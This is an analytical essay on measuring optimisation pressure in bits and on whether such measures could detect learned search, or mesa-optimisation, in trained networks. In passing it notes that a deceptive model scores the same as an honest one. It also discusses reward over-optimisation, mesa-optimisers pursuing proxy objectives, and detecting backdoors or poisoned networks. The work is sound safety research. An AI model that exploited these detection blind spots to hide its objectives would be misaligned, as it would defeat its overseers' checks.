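1/3 × log₂(2) + 1/3 × log₂(1) + 1/3 × log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.33 + 0 − 0.19 = 0.14 bits

The even gamble between worst and best scores about −0.02 bits, so the order is now right. Making the middle outcome certain changed the world by much more than 0.14 bits, but the follow-up treats the excess as "wasted motion".

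One difficulty with this measure is that it gives an infinite score to a system that always achieves the best outcome. No other distribution does as well, and the divergence from the default is infinite when the new distribution rules out something the default allowed. A maze agent that never fails to take the best exit would therefore score infinitely many bits, whether it had searched for the route or memorised it.

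Giving up the coin-flip condition also means that single outcomes have no score. Suppose the left exit is better in the earlier maze with two exits. An agent that goes left 90% of the time, instead of the default 50%, scores 0.74 bits. If it behaves this way in half of its runs and follows the default in the rest, it goes left 70% of the time overall. The two scores average 0.37 bits, but the pooled runs score only 0.13 bits.

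Someone using this measure to look for occasional search would therefore need to separate the runs that involve search from those that don't, which requires knowing which are which. Scoring each input separately would help, but a deterministic network produces only one outcome per input, so repeating the run wouldn't give a wider distribution.

### The default distribution

All these measures depend on a default distribution. A participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would otherwise have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy, the robot gets 11 bits. If someone else would have tidied it half the time, the robot gets 1 bit for the same work.

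Another participant found it odd that learning more about how an optimiser works should make its results count as less optimised. The reply was that the default describes the room without the robot, so knowing exactly what the robot will do doesn't reduce its score. One could run an experiment comparing the same messy room with and without the robot. A third participant thought finding the right default was essentially "the entire problem".

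Demski makes a more basic objection in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), using Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving you to the airport in an unfamiliar city. You cannot predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. The default is supposed to be a friend who turns at random, but you actually believe your friend will reach the airport whichever turns they take. To construct the default, you have to forget that the driver has a destination and keep everything else you know. Demski suspects that any algorithm for doing this would need an "agency detector", in which case the measure can check a suspected agent but cannot find one.

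This objection is weaker for a whole network than for a driver, because developers know exactly where the network is and can take it out. They still have to decide what to put in its place. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests a reference agent, which might take no action at all, but the choice can determine the result. Suppose a trained agent always reaches the exit of a maze in time. If random moves would succeed once in 1,024 runs, the agent gets 10 bits. If the reference agent follows walls and succeeds half the time, the trained agent gets 1 bit. The wall-follower is closer to the question of whether the network does more than apply heuristics, but a high score against it might only mean that the network has learned better heuristics. (Bits of selection applied to network parameters need a default too, over possible networks instead of outcomes.)

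Demski's objection applies fully inside the network. To measure how much a learned search contributes, someone would have to remove it and leave everything else working, which requires already knowing where it is. Altair replied to Demski that one can avoid deleting the optimiser by comparing its path with the average over all possible paths. But he accepted that this doesn't help anyone tell by looking inside a neural network whether it contains a powerful optimiser.

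Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* suggests locating an optimiser by changing parts of a system one at a time and seeing which changes destroy the optimisation. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The method is to flip one cell, run the grid forward and measure the result again. If the optimisation disappears, that cell may be part of the optimiser, though the flip might instead have created a moving pattern that crashed into it. This could narrow down the optimiser's location, but it requires a measure of optimisation to begin with, so it cannot supply the first default.

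Demski's alternative avoids the artificial default. An observer regards a system as optimising for a goal if the observer, after learning what the system chose, would make the same choice to pursue that goal. This test relies only on the observer's honest beliefs, but it gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a number of bits. The answer also depends on the observer's ability. A strong chess player would not copy a weaker player's moves, so might not recognise that the weaker player is trying to win. Demski suggests that observers with less information or computing time could recognise weaker agents as optimisers.

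### The target ordering

The ranking is also a free choice. Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* describes the problem as a paradox, because whatever state a system ends up in, some ranking puts that state first. If you toss a fair coin 20 times and rank the resulting sequence above the other 1,048,575, the result counts as 20 bits of optimisation.

Altair replies that we already know how to deal with this for coins. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a coin has two heads. After 20 heads in a row, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the two-headed coin, because a fair coin would do this only once in about a million attempts. An irregular sequence is just as unlikely from a fair coin, and a coin could be rigged to produce it, but every possible sequence would need its own rigged coin. If the 1 in 1,000 chance is split among all these rigged coins, each is so improbable in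 advance that the odds after 20 tosses are still about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a fair coin.

To apply this to optimisation, Altair proposes penalising complex targets according to their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Each additional bit of program length halves the target's prior probability, so a target that takes 20 bits to specify roughly cancels out 20 bits of apparent optimisation. In 2008, Yudkowsky made a similar proposal to use some of the evidence to infer what a mind wants and how powerful it is, then check whether this predicts the rest well enough to justify the added complexity. For a trained network, that could mean inferring the target from one set of runs and scoring the network on another.

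The reply is incomplete. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a detector would need a substitute, such as the length of a description under a fixed compression scheme. In *Draft: Inferring minimizers*, Altair asks exactly how the penalty would apply to a system that changes over time, but the draft ends without an answer.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) takes a related approach that does not require a ranking. It compares the complexity of a system's output with a regulator on and with it off. The reduction in complexity corresponds, to within a constant, to the strength of the evidence that the regulator is on. The reduction will be small if the output is already simple with the regulator off. The method still needs an "off" condition as the default, and a system can simplify output without searching. A thermostat that turns a fluctuating temperature into a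 steady one would probably do well on this test.

A penalty on complexity cannot make up for a bad default distribution either. One participant in *How to measure optimisation power* suggested scoring a system against every possible goal and keeping the highest score, but then noticed that everything would appear to have the goal of obeying the laws of physics and to achieve it perfectly. That goal may be fairly simple, so the penalty might not rule it out. It scores 0 bits only if the default distribution already gives outcomes that obey those laws a probability of 1.

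A detector of mesa-optimisation that used the training objective as its ranking would miss some of the systems that matter most. For example, the maze agent that heads for red objects instead of doors would score poorly however skilfully it planned its routes. Trying many rankings would make it easier to find the agent's real target, but would also raise the risk of finding a ranking that fits by chance. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour, involves the same choice of target.

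The complexity penalty reduces accidental matches, but it makes complicated mesa-objectives harder to detect. Altair argues that a target stored inside an optimiser must be much smaller than a full description of the system's state, since the optimiser is only part of that system. This limits how complicated the target can be, but a large network can still store a very complicated one. If training has produced a planner with a messy collection of goals, a strict penalty could cancel out most of the evidence that it is optimising.

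## Measuring the pressure that training applies

Training pressure acts on the selection of the network itself, before the network affects any outcomes. Gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of eliminating candidates from a list, so a training log has no record of a candidate pool being halved. A measurement in bits has to be derived from the loss that training reached, the path it took, or the region of parameter space where it stopped.

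### Scoring the result

The most direct measure applies Yudkowsky's formula to networks instead of outcomes. It ranks networks by loss, and its default is the distribution from which developers draw a network's random starting parameters (a convenient choice, but as open to dispute as any other default):

result score = −log₂(probability that a randomly initialised network has a loss at or below the trained network's)

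To estimate the score, draw many random networks, measure the loss of each on the training data, and count how many reach the target.

Each extra bit doubles the number of random networks needed for one expected success, from about a million for a 20-bit score to about a trillion for a 40-bit score. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe earlier experiments, on very simple tasks only, with a "Guess & Check" algorithm that draws random parameters until one set gets the loss below a threshold. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimates a related quantity, the probability that training ends at a particular function. For each estimate, the researchers trained between 10,000 and a million small networks and counted how often each function appeared. Even with a million samples, counting gives little information about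 probabilities far below one in a million, or 20 bits.

Cheaper sampling wouldn't make this score a detector of learned search, because any two networks with equal loss get the same score. The proof takes two lines:

1. The score of a network with loss ℓ is −log₂ P(loss ≤ ℓ), where P depends only on the architecture, the initialisation and the data.
2. So if networks A and B both have loss ℓ, then score(A) = −log₂ P(loss ≤ ℓ) = score(B).

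Suppose one network solves the training mazes by planning and another by looking up stored moves, and both have the same loss. If one random network in 2⁵⁰ does as well, both score 50 bits. A deceptive model also scores the same as an honest one with the same training loss. No threshold on the score can separate either pair, because the score depends only on the loss.

The planner might do better on new mazes. The scores would then differ, but only because the losses do, and an ordinary performance test would already have found that. Two networks with different architectures can also have equal losses and different scores, because random networks of one architecture succeed more often than those of the other. The score is mainly useful for comparing tasks. A loss of 0.1 might be easy to reach on one task and extremely hard on another, and the score would measure that difference in difficulty.

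### Steps and compute

Developers already record the length of a training run, so steps and compute are the easiest measures of pressure to obtain. In their model of mesa-optimisation, Hubinger and colleagues assume that the number of bits the base optimiser applies grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

Training steps don't each apply a fixed amount of selection. With a learning rate of zero, a run could last a million steps and leave the network unchanged. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report a more realistic case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and used them to improve a language model's answers. They quadrupled the number of steps used to train the reward model in two ways. Making four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference to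 the quality of the language model's answers, but making one pass over four times as much data made the answers substantially better.

Compute can be calculated from the size of the network and the amount of data. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives the arithmetic for a square matrix of N² parameters. Processing one token (a word or part of a word) takes N² multiply-adds to produce an output and another 2N² to calculate the gradients. The total is three multiply-adds per parameter per token, excluding the network's attention calculations. Training an 8-billion-parameter network on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10²² multiply-adds.

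The same article shows why this number can mislead. It compares full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter of an existing model, with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA uses slightly more than two-thirds as much compute per pass, but it matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths problems. Measured by compute, full fine-tuning applied nearly 50% more pressure for the same improvement.

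Training steps and compute can distinguish networks with equal loss, but they can also give different scores to identical networks. If two runs end with the same parameters but one took twice as long, their scores differ even though the networks contain the same algorithm.

### Information from examples and rewards

Another approach is to measure how much information the training data could have given the network. For ordinary next-word training, the loss gives an estimate. *LoRA Without Regret* puts typical language-model losses at around 1 bit per token, so a thousand-token example provides up to about a thousand bits.

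Reinforcement learning offers far less. In policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models to reason, the model makes an attempt and receives a reward at the end. The update multiplies two things. One is the direction in parameter space that would make the attempt more likely. The other is the advantage, a number for how much better the attempt went than expected. The model and its attempt fix the direction, so only the advantage can carry information about what earns reward. If it can take B different values, then:

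information per attempt ≤ entropy of the advantage ≤ log₂ B

If each attempt is scored only as pass or fail, it provides at most 1 bit. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, which gives at most about 5.3 million bits.

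These figures are upper limits. A model that passes half the time gets one bit from each result, but one that passes 1% of the time gets only 0.08 bits on average, and one that always fails gets none. The limit of about one bit also depends on the training method. An algorithm that trained the model to predict its observations as well as its rewards could extract much more information from each attempt.

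The amount of information available can be very different from the amount of selection that took place. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained only 13 numbers, which fixed random matrices spread across the network. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, rose from 76% to 91%.

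Each of the 13 numbers takes 16 bits to store, so the whole change takes 208 bits. Given the original model and the fixed matrices, the run could only have ended at one of 2²⁰⁸ networks, and it can't have halved that set more than 208 times. The run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. Two reasonable ways of counting bits for the same run therefore give limits that differ by a factor of more than 400.

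Neither number predicts how much the model improves. Supervised training on worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on a worked solution doesn't separate the details that matter from those that don't, so the model uses up capacity on irrelevant ones, whereas a reward depends only on success.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how the researchers ran the test. In a second set-up, the model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and training the 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%. Its average over six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. The model may also have seen similar problems in its original training. If so, the 208 bits may mostly have brought out abilities the model already had.

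Millidge offers a similar explanation in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a post he labels speculative. He notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, and that it works better than supervised training on the model's own successful attempts, even though supervised training gets far more bits from the same text. He thinks nearly all of the few bits from rewards are about the task, while most of the bits from predicting words are not. In his view, so few bits can have a large effect because the starting model is already close to one that succeeds, but they would not be enough to learn a language from scratch.

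A measure of pressure therefore depends heavily on its starting point. Reinforcement learning might add almost nothing to the total measured from random parameters, but the same run could account for all the pressure, and a large change in behaviour, if the measurement starts from the model just before that run.

### Distance from the starting model

KL divergence can measure how far training has moved a model's behaviour. For a language model, an analyst can estimate it by having the trained model write many answers and averaging the difference between the log probabilities that the trained and starting models give them. This takes little compute even for a large model, because it only requires running both models on the same text. The result depends on which prompts the analyst uses, and it can be very large without any useful learning. For example, if an untrained network gives equal probability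 to each of 100,000 tokens, a network that always writes the same token is 16.6 bits away from it per token, which is the largest distance possible.

Best-of-n selection is a simple case where the divergence has a formula. A model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. When n = 64, narrowing the candidates to one takes six halvings, or 6 bits by counting.

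The KL divergence is smaller. Give each possible answer a rank u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that the original model's answers are spread evenly between the two. The best of n answers has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while the original density is 1 everywhere. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n for the best of n answers. For n = 64:

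KL = ln 64 − 63/64 = 4.16 − 0.98 ≈ 3.17 nats

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits, so this is 4.58 bits. The figure is less than 6 bits because, more than a third of the time, the best of 64 answers falls outside the top 1/64 of what the model could write.

The formula gives a maximum, because it assumes that no two answers tie. If the model always wrote the same answer, choosing among 64 copies would change nothing, so the divergence would be zero, but the count would still be 6 bits. Without ties, Yudkowsky's measure averages 6.84 bits, though one random answer would already average 1.44. A report of "bits of optimisation" therefore needs to state which formula was used.

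### How reward over-optimisation uses this distance

Researchers use the best-of-n formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, to study over-optimisation, in which selecting harder for a measured reward eventually makes the intended result worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call it the "conventional optimization-pressure coordinate". It is the closest thing in this research to an established measure of optimisation pressure.

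Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then improved a language model's answers according to the proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and checked the results against the gold model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score fits these curves:

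best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise and then fall. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats. The gold score is 0.8 at both 1 nat and 16 nats, so sixteen times the pressure can lead to the same true performance. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it still fitted at 60,000.

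The distance is therefore a useful measure within a single method, but not for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar changes in score, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* concludes that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Some changes to a model increase the distance without affecting either reward, while a very small, well-aimed change could alter its behaviour substantially. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, but that score is a result of optimisation, so the equal-loss argument applies to it with reward in place of loss.

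The reinforcement-learning curve also fits some methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests methods that train a language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the curve, so the exact shape is uncertain.

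Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data to the picture. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and K is the permitted KL divergence in nats. The average improvement is at most:

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

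For best-of-64, K is 3.17, which limits the improvement to 2.52 standard deviations. Perfect selection among 64 random answers would achieve about 2.3, so the limit is fairly tight. But if p is 0.01 and there are only 1,000 comparisons, the data term is ln 21, or 3.04. Increasing K beyond that can't raise the limit, because the proxy doesn't contain enough information for a larger K to help.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak improvement across dataset sizes, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. The result clearly rules out a straight line in M but barely distinguishes between the two curves. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training the language model that wrote them.

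Two systems can have the same KL divergence from the original model even if only one of them searches, which is a problem for using this divergence as a test for mesa-optimisation. Choosing the best of 64 answers instead of generating just one raises the pressure, measured as KL divergence, from 0 to as much as 4.58 bits without changing any of the language model's parameters. The combined system does search, since it generates 64 answers and compares them, but its developers built that search. If they then trained another network to produce answers directly with the same probabilities, its KL divergence from the original would be identical, even if it never compared any options.

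### The region around a solution

The remaining measures estimate how precisely training had to set a network's parameters to produce its behaviour. The more the parameters can change without affecting that behaviour, the wider the range of values that would have worked.

Scherlis and Belrose call the size of this target the local volume. They start from the trained network and include the surrounding networks whose outputs stay within a small KL divergence of its own, usually 0.01 nats. To make the region well defined, they include a network only if every point on the straight line to it also stays within the limit. The score is then:

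solution score = −log₂(probability that random initialisation lands in this region)

To estimate the volume of the region, researchers choose random directions in parameter space and find how far they can move in each before the outputs change too much. In a space with n parameters, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of the nth power of that distance, so the estimate is extremely sensitive to rare directions. With a million parameters, a direction in which the region extends just 1% further contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much to the average. A random sample will almost certainly miss the directions that contribute most, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* says the simple estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

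To improve the estimate, the researchers propose sampling flatter directions more often, using gradient information that common training algorithms already keep, and correcting the average for this. Large overestimates remain unlikely, so when two versions of the method disagree, the one that gives the larger volume is probably more accurate. The researchers also weight the region by the initialisation distribution, because some parameters have no effect on the test data and would otherwise make the region's volume infinite.

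The method was tested on three networks: a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, an image classifier with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million. For Pythia, the estimated probability was about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or 1.2 billion bits. Storing the model at 32 bits per parameter would take about 1 billion bits, so the score is well above the length of the network's shortest description. The estimate's error is unknown because nobody has an independent value for the volume of a network this large.

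The estimate at least changes in sensible ways. Pythia's local volume shrank throughout training, as expected if the network was learning more. The image classifier provides a better test. The researchers trained one version normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images while still fitting its ordinary training data. The poisoned version ended with a smaller volume, and therefore a higher score. This difference appeared even when they measured volume on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

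A solution measure depends on what happens when the parameters change, as well as on the loss at their current values. It can therefore separate networks that look the same on the training data, which the result score can't do. Suppose two networks have equal loss, but one needs ten parameters set to within 1/1,024 of their possible range and the other needs twenty. If nothing else affects their scores, they are 100 and 200 bits.

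The measurements depend on when and how they are made, though. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume became the smaller one only after about 30,000 steps. Its volume also seemed to collapse when the researchers used a much stricter limit on changes in output, but they traced this to rounding errors.

### Description length and the learning coefficient

Local volume is closely related to description length, the number of bits needed to send something to another person. Imagine sending a dataset by first describing a network and then correcting its predictions. The total is:

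bits to specify the network + bits to encode the data using the network

If the receiver knows the initialisation distribution, a less precise description of the network takes fewer bits. For example, if parameters are initially spread evenly over some space and any setting within a region covering 1/1,024 of it will do, specifying the network takes 10 bits. A larger region takes fewer bits to specify, but may include networks that predict the data less well.

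Calculating the length from the loss curve takes less compute. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and train it in the same way as each example arrives. The number of bits needed to send an example is its loss just before the network trains on it, so the total loss over the first pass through the data is the length of the whole message. Subtracting the number of bits needed to send the data with the finished network gives a rough estimate of how much information the network absorbed. If a million tokens take an average of 3 bits each during training and 2.5 bits each afterwards, the difference is 500,000 bits.

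Calculating that estimate requires the training log, and the result would change if the same network had learned faster or slower. Thinking Machines also warns that the first-pass total measures what it would take to memorise the dataset, which is more than a network needs to do well on new data.

The local learning coefficient also measures the region around a solution, but it describes how quickly the region shrinks. As Scherlis and Belrose explain, it comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different parameter settings can behave in the same way. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most c above the minimum. For small c:

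V(c) is approximately proportional to c^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Halving the permitted extra loss divides the volume by 2^λ, and so requires λ more bits of precision.

Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The region with loss below c is a circle with area πc, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead x², changes in y have no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √c, and λ is 1/2. A lower λ means that more of the parameters, or combinations of them, can change without much effect on the loss, which mathematicians call degeneracy. With N parameters and no degeneracy, λ is N/2.

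Researchers usually estimate λ by adding noise to training and measuring the loss as the parameters move around the solution. This can take many passes through the data, whereas estimating local volume needs relatively few samples. The results aren't interchangeable. In the local volume experiments, the region shrank as if there were no degeneracy, which would put λ at its maximum, but published learning coefficients are lower. Scherlis and Belrose think the difference comes from their use of KL divergence instead of loss, or from weighting by the initialisation distribution.

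Neither measure detects search. Overfitting separated the poisoned classifier from the clean one, and there is no reason to think that either was comparing options. Search also doesn't have a predictable effect on complexity, since a planner could be simpler or more complex than a lookup table that does equally well, depending on the task. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a general method for solving mazes can have a much shorter description than the list of turns for one long maze. For a maze with ten left-or-right turns, however, the list takes 10 bits, and the general method would be longer.

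Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring local volume on a narrow set of inputs, such as maths problems, to learn how hard a model is "thinking" about them. They also hope the method will eventually help find hidden behaviour such as backdoors. They call the first idea more speculative, and their experiments test neither. Even if the first idea worked, a long sequence of precise heuristics could look as demanding as a search.

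### Who could compute each measure

Nobody knows how inaccurate an estimate of local volume would be for the leading language models of 2025, which Thinking Machines puts at more than a trillion parameters, over 30,000 times the size of Pythia 31M. This might be a bigger obstacle than computing power. With 100 directions, 20 steps to find the edge in each, and the roughly 11,000 tokens used for Pythia at each step, the model would process about 22 million tokens, which is very little compared with training.

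The measures also differ in the access they require. A developer can read the number of training steps and the compute used from a log, but an outsider usually depends on what the developer publishes. An outsider with a copy of the parameters can study the region around the solution without knowing how long training took, but still needs the initialisation distribution to convert the region's volume into bits. The verdicts below are judgements based on the inputs and computation each measure needs.

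| Measure | Inputs | Feasible for a 2026 language model? | Possible for an outsider without training logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result score | Initialisation distribution, training data, final loss | No, random sampling would almost never succeed | No |
| Training steps | Number of parameter updates | Yes | Only if the developer publishes it |
| Compute | Number of parameters and tokens, or hardware records | Yes | Roughly, if the developer publishes enough details |
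| Information from rewards | Number of attempts and possible rewards | Yes, as an upper limit | Yes, if those numbers are public, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Output probabilities from both models | Yes | Only with access to both models' probabilities |
| Description length from the loss curve | Loss on each example before training on it, and the finished model's loss | Yes | No, unless the developer publishes the losses |
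| Local volume | Parameters, initialisation distribution, sample inputs | Possibly, but with unknown error | Only with the parameters and the initialisation distribution |
| Local learning coefficient | Parameters, gradients, data similar to the training data | Uncertain, because sampling may take many passes | Only with the parameters and suitable data |

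## Inferring learned search from training pressure

A developer with a reliable figure for the bits of selection that training applied to a network still needs to know what those bits went into before inferring anything about learned search. They could have gone into tuning heuristics, building a search, or both. Hubinger and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of this split, in which it depends mainly on how varied the training tasks are.

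### Tuning or search

The model starts from the hypothesis that any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits of optimisation, which can come from the base optimiser or from the trained network as it runs. Training has P bits to spend, and the environment contains N task instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a learned search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs costs f(x) of the P bits. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning heuristics. A heuristic tuned for one instance is no help with another, so each instance gets only 1/N of the tuning. A search can work on whichever instance the network faces, so each instance gets all x bits of it. The total for each instance is:

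(P − f(x))/N + x

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training selects the x that maximises this total while keeping f(x) at or below P. They conclude that mesa-optimisation becomes more favourable as N grows. The derivation and numbers that follow illustrate their formula and do not come from the paper.

If f is smooth and gets steeper as x increases, the total peaks where its slope is zero:

1 − f′(x)/N = 0, so f′(x) = N

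P has dropped out. One more bit of search adds 1 bit to every instance and takes f′(x)/N bits of tuning away from it, and neither amount depends on how many bits training has altogether. P matters only as a ceiling, because training can't spend more on search than it has. (If even the smallest amount of search costs more than N bits per bit, the best x is zero.)

Take f(x) = 10x², for example. Its slope is 20x, so the best x is N/20 whenever P can pay for it.

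| Task instances (N) | Training pressure (P) | Search (x) | Cost of the search | Tuning per instance | Total per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 bits | 1 bit | 10 bits | 49.5 bits | 50.5 bits |
| 20 | 10,000 bits | 1 bit | 10 bits | 499.5 bits | 500.5 bits |
| 400 | 1,000 bits | 10 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| 400 | 10,000 bits | 20 bits | 4,000 bits | 15 bits | 35 bits |

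With 20 instances, increasing the pressure tenfold doesn't change the amount of search. With 400 instances, the best amount of search is 20 bits, which requires 4,000 bits of pressure. A run with only 1,000 bits reaches 10 bits of search, while any pressure beyond 4,000 bits goes into tuning. A detector that relied on P would therefore score the network with 20 instances and 10,000 bits of pressure, which does 1 bit of search, higher than the network with 400 instances and 1,000 bits of pressure, which does 10.

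The result changes if every bit of search takes the same number of bits of optimisation to build, say 50. With 49 instances, search always gains less than it takes to build, so training builds none however long it lasts. With 51 instances, search always gains more than it takes to build, so training puts all its optimisation into search, producing 20 bits when P is 1,000 and 200 when P is 10,000. In practice the increase would stop at some point, because a network can do only a limited amount of computation each time it runs.

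A third possibility is that a search needs several working parts before it helps at all. Suppose those parts take 500 bits to build, and each bit of search then takes another 50. With 100 instances, a run that uses all P bits on search gets (P − 500)/50 bits per instance, and a run that uses them all on tuning gets P/100. These are equal when P is 1,000, so search is better only above that. A detector based on training pressure needs this kind of threshold, but the threshold depends on the tasks. With 60 instances it is 3,000 bits, and with 50 or fewer there isn't one.

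Whether P is informative depends on the shape of f, which Hubinger and colleagues do not estimate for any network. They also acknowledge that N is vague. An environment might always have the same general layout but random details, or it might contain two broad categories of fairly similar tasks, and N depends on the level at which someone divides it up. They suggest varying the diversity at one level and holding the others constant. This allows a comparison of two sets of mazes, but it doesn't give a value of N for a large collection of text.

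### Whether search costs the same everywhere

The model assumes that f does not depend on the environment, because optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever a system applies it. When this part of the paper appeared online, one reader objected that this is true only of idealised reasoners with unlimited computing power. An efficient search has to contain knowledge of its subject, or it will repeat work already done in training. The reader pointed out that many hard problems become easy when they have a particular structure, but a search has to have learned about that structure to exploit it. For instance, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general but easy if the connections run one way and never loop back.

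One author agreed that f varies, but expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimisation they need, not in how hard it is to build something that optimises. The reader had the opposite intuition, and neither of them had data. The published paper describes the difficulty of building an optimiser as "relatively independent" of the environment.

This disagreement affects the model's main conclusion. Suppose the optimisation needed to learn search, f(x), grows in proportion to N, so that it is 10x² with 20 instances and 200x² with 400. The best x is then 1 bit in both cases, since the slope of f(x) is Nx, which equals N when x is 1. More varied tasks would need a search that handles more kinds of task, and the extra optimisation needed to learn it would cancel out the advantage of searching.

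### Conditions outside the formula

*Risks from Learned Optimization* also hypothesises that several conditions not included in the formula affect whether training produces a mesa-optimiser.

| Condition | Effect on the chance of a mesa-optimiser | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bias towards short descriptions | Raises it | A search procedure can replace a long list of answers |
| Memory between steps | Raises it | The network has more time to finish a computation and can reuse earlier results |
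| A need to predict people | Raises it | Machinery for modelling other people's choices could also make choices |
| Greater model capacity | Mostly raises it | The network can represent more algorithms, although a smaller one has more need to compress |
| Intermediate stages that don't improve performance | Lowers it | Gradient descent has no path of steady improvement to follow |
| A penalty on running time | Lowers it | Training does more of the work in advance |
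| Built-in search | Lowers it | A learned search has less to add |

Compression helps most when a task has many details but a common structure. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but one general strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in all of them. Random noise has no such structure, so a network that has to classify it gains nothing from a general procedure.

Hubinger and colleagues call the condition about intermediate stages reachability. Gradient descent tends to find algorithms that it can reach through a series of small improvements. If a partly built search doesn't improve performance, training may never complete it. The earlier example, in which a search requires a fixed 500 bits, is a simple version of this problem, but it assumes that training will build the search once it has enough bits. Real gradient descent might stay with heuristics indefinitely, even if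 a search would do better.

Penalties on running time should make mesa-optimisation less likely, but they could also make any mesa-optimiser that does appear more likely to have the wrong objective. Working out at run time which actions serve the base objective takes computation, and a network can save some of it by pursuing simpler proxies. In the paper's example, a child who cares only about spreading its genes would see a reason to avoid stubbing its toe only after working out that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Humans can skip this computation because they evolved to dislike pain.

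Two training runs could have the same P but differ in all these respects. Anyone who wanted to infer search from training pressure would also need to record these factors, and would still have no formula for combining them.

### Could heuristics be enough?

The same reader questioned whether hard tasks require a learned search. The reader argued that, with enough capacity and training, a very large bundle of heuristics could play chess well, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, might already do so with its built-in tree search switched off. An author replied that without the tree search AlphaZero is strong but not superhuman, at about the level of an International Master. The author suspected that its network already does some searching internally and would need to do more to match the full program. The reader suspected instead that if the network does search, a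 larger one trained in the same way would not.

Another participant offered a counterexample based on a hash function, which scrambles text so thoroughly that the only practical way to learn the result is to run the function. Two players start with an empty string. On each turn, one of them adds an A or a B, and the hash of the result becomes the new string. After ten turns, the first player wins if the string's first bit is 1. No rule of thumb can distinguish a good position from a bad one, so a player apparently has to work through the possible moves.

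In this form the game is a weak counterexample, because at most 1,023 positions can arise before the final move, and a network could memorise all of them. The participant also suggested a one-player version that begins with a random string, which is much harder to memorise. A player who chooses moves without looking ahead wins half the time, while one who can compute the hash and try ten sequences of moves wins about 99.9% of the time. But a win scores only 1 bit under Yudkowsky's formula, because random play also wins half the time. A task can therefore require search even though success at it scores very low.

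The reader accepted the example and limited the claim about heuristics to "realistic" tasks, but did not yet know how to define them, so neither side has a test. The hash game shows that search is useful for some tasks, but few tasks that developers care about are as free of patterns. Chess has plenty of patterns, and nobody in the discussion could say how well a network could play by using them without looking ahead.

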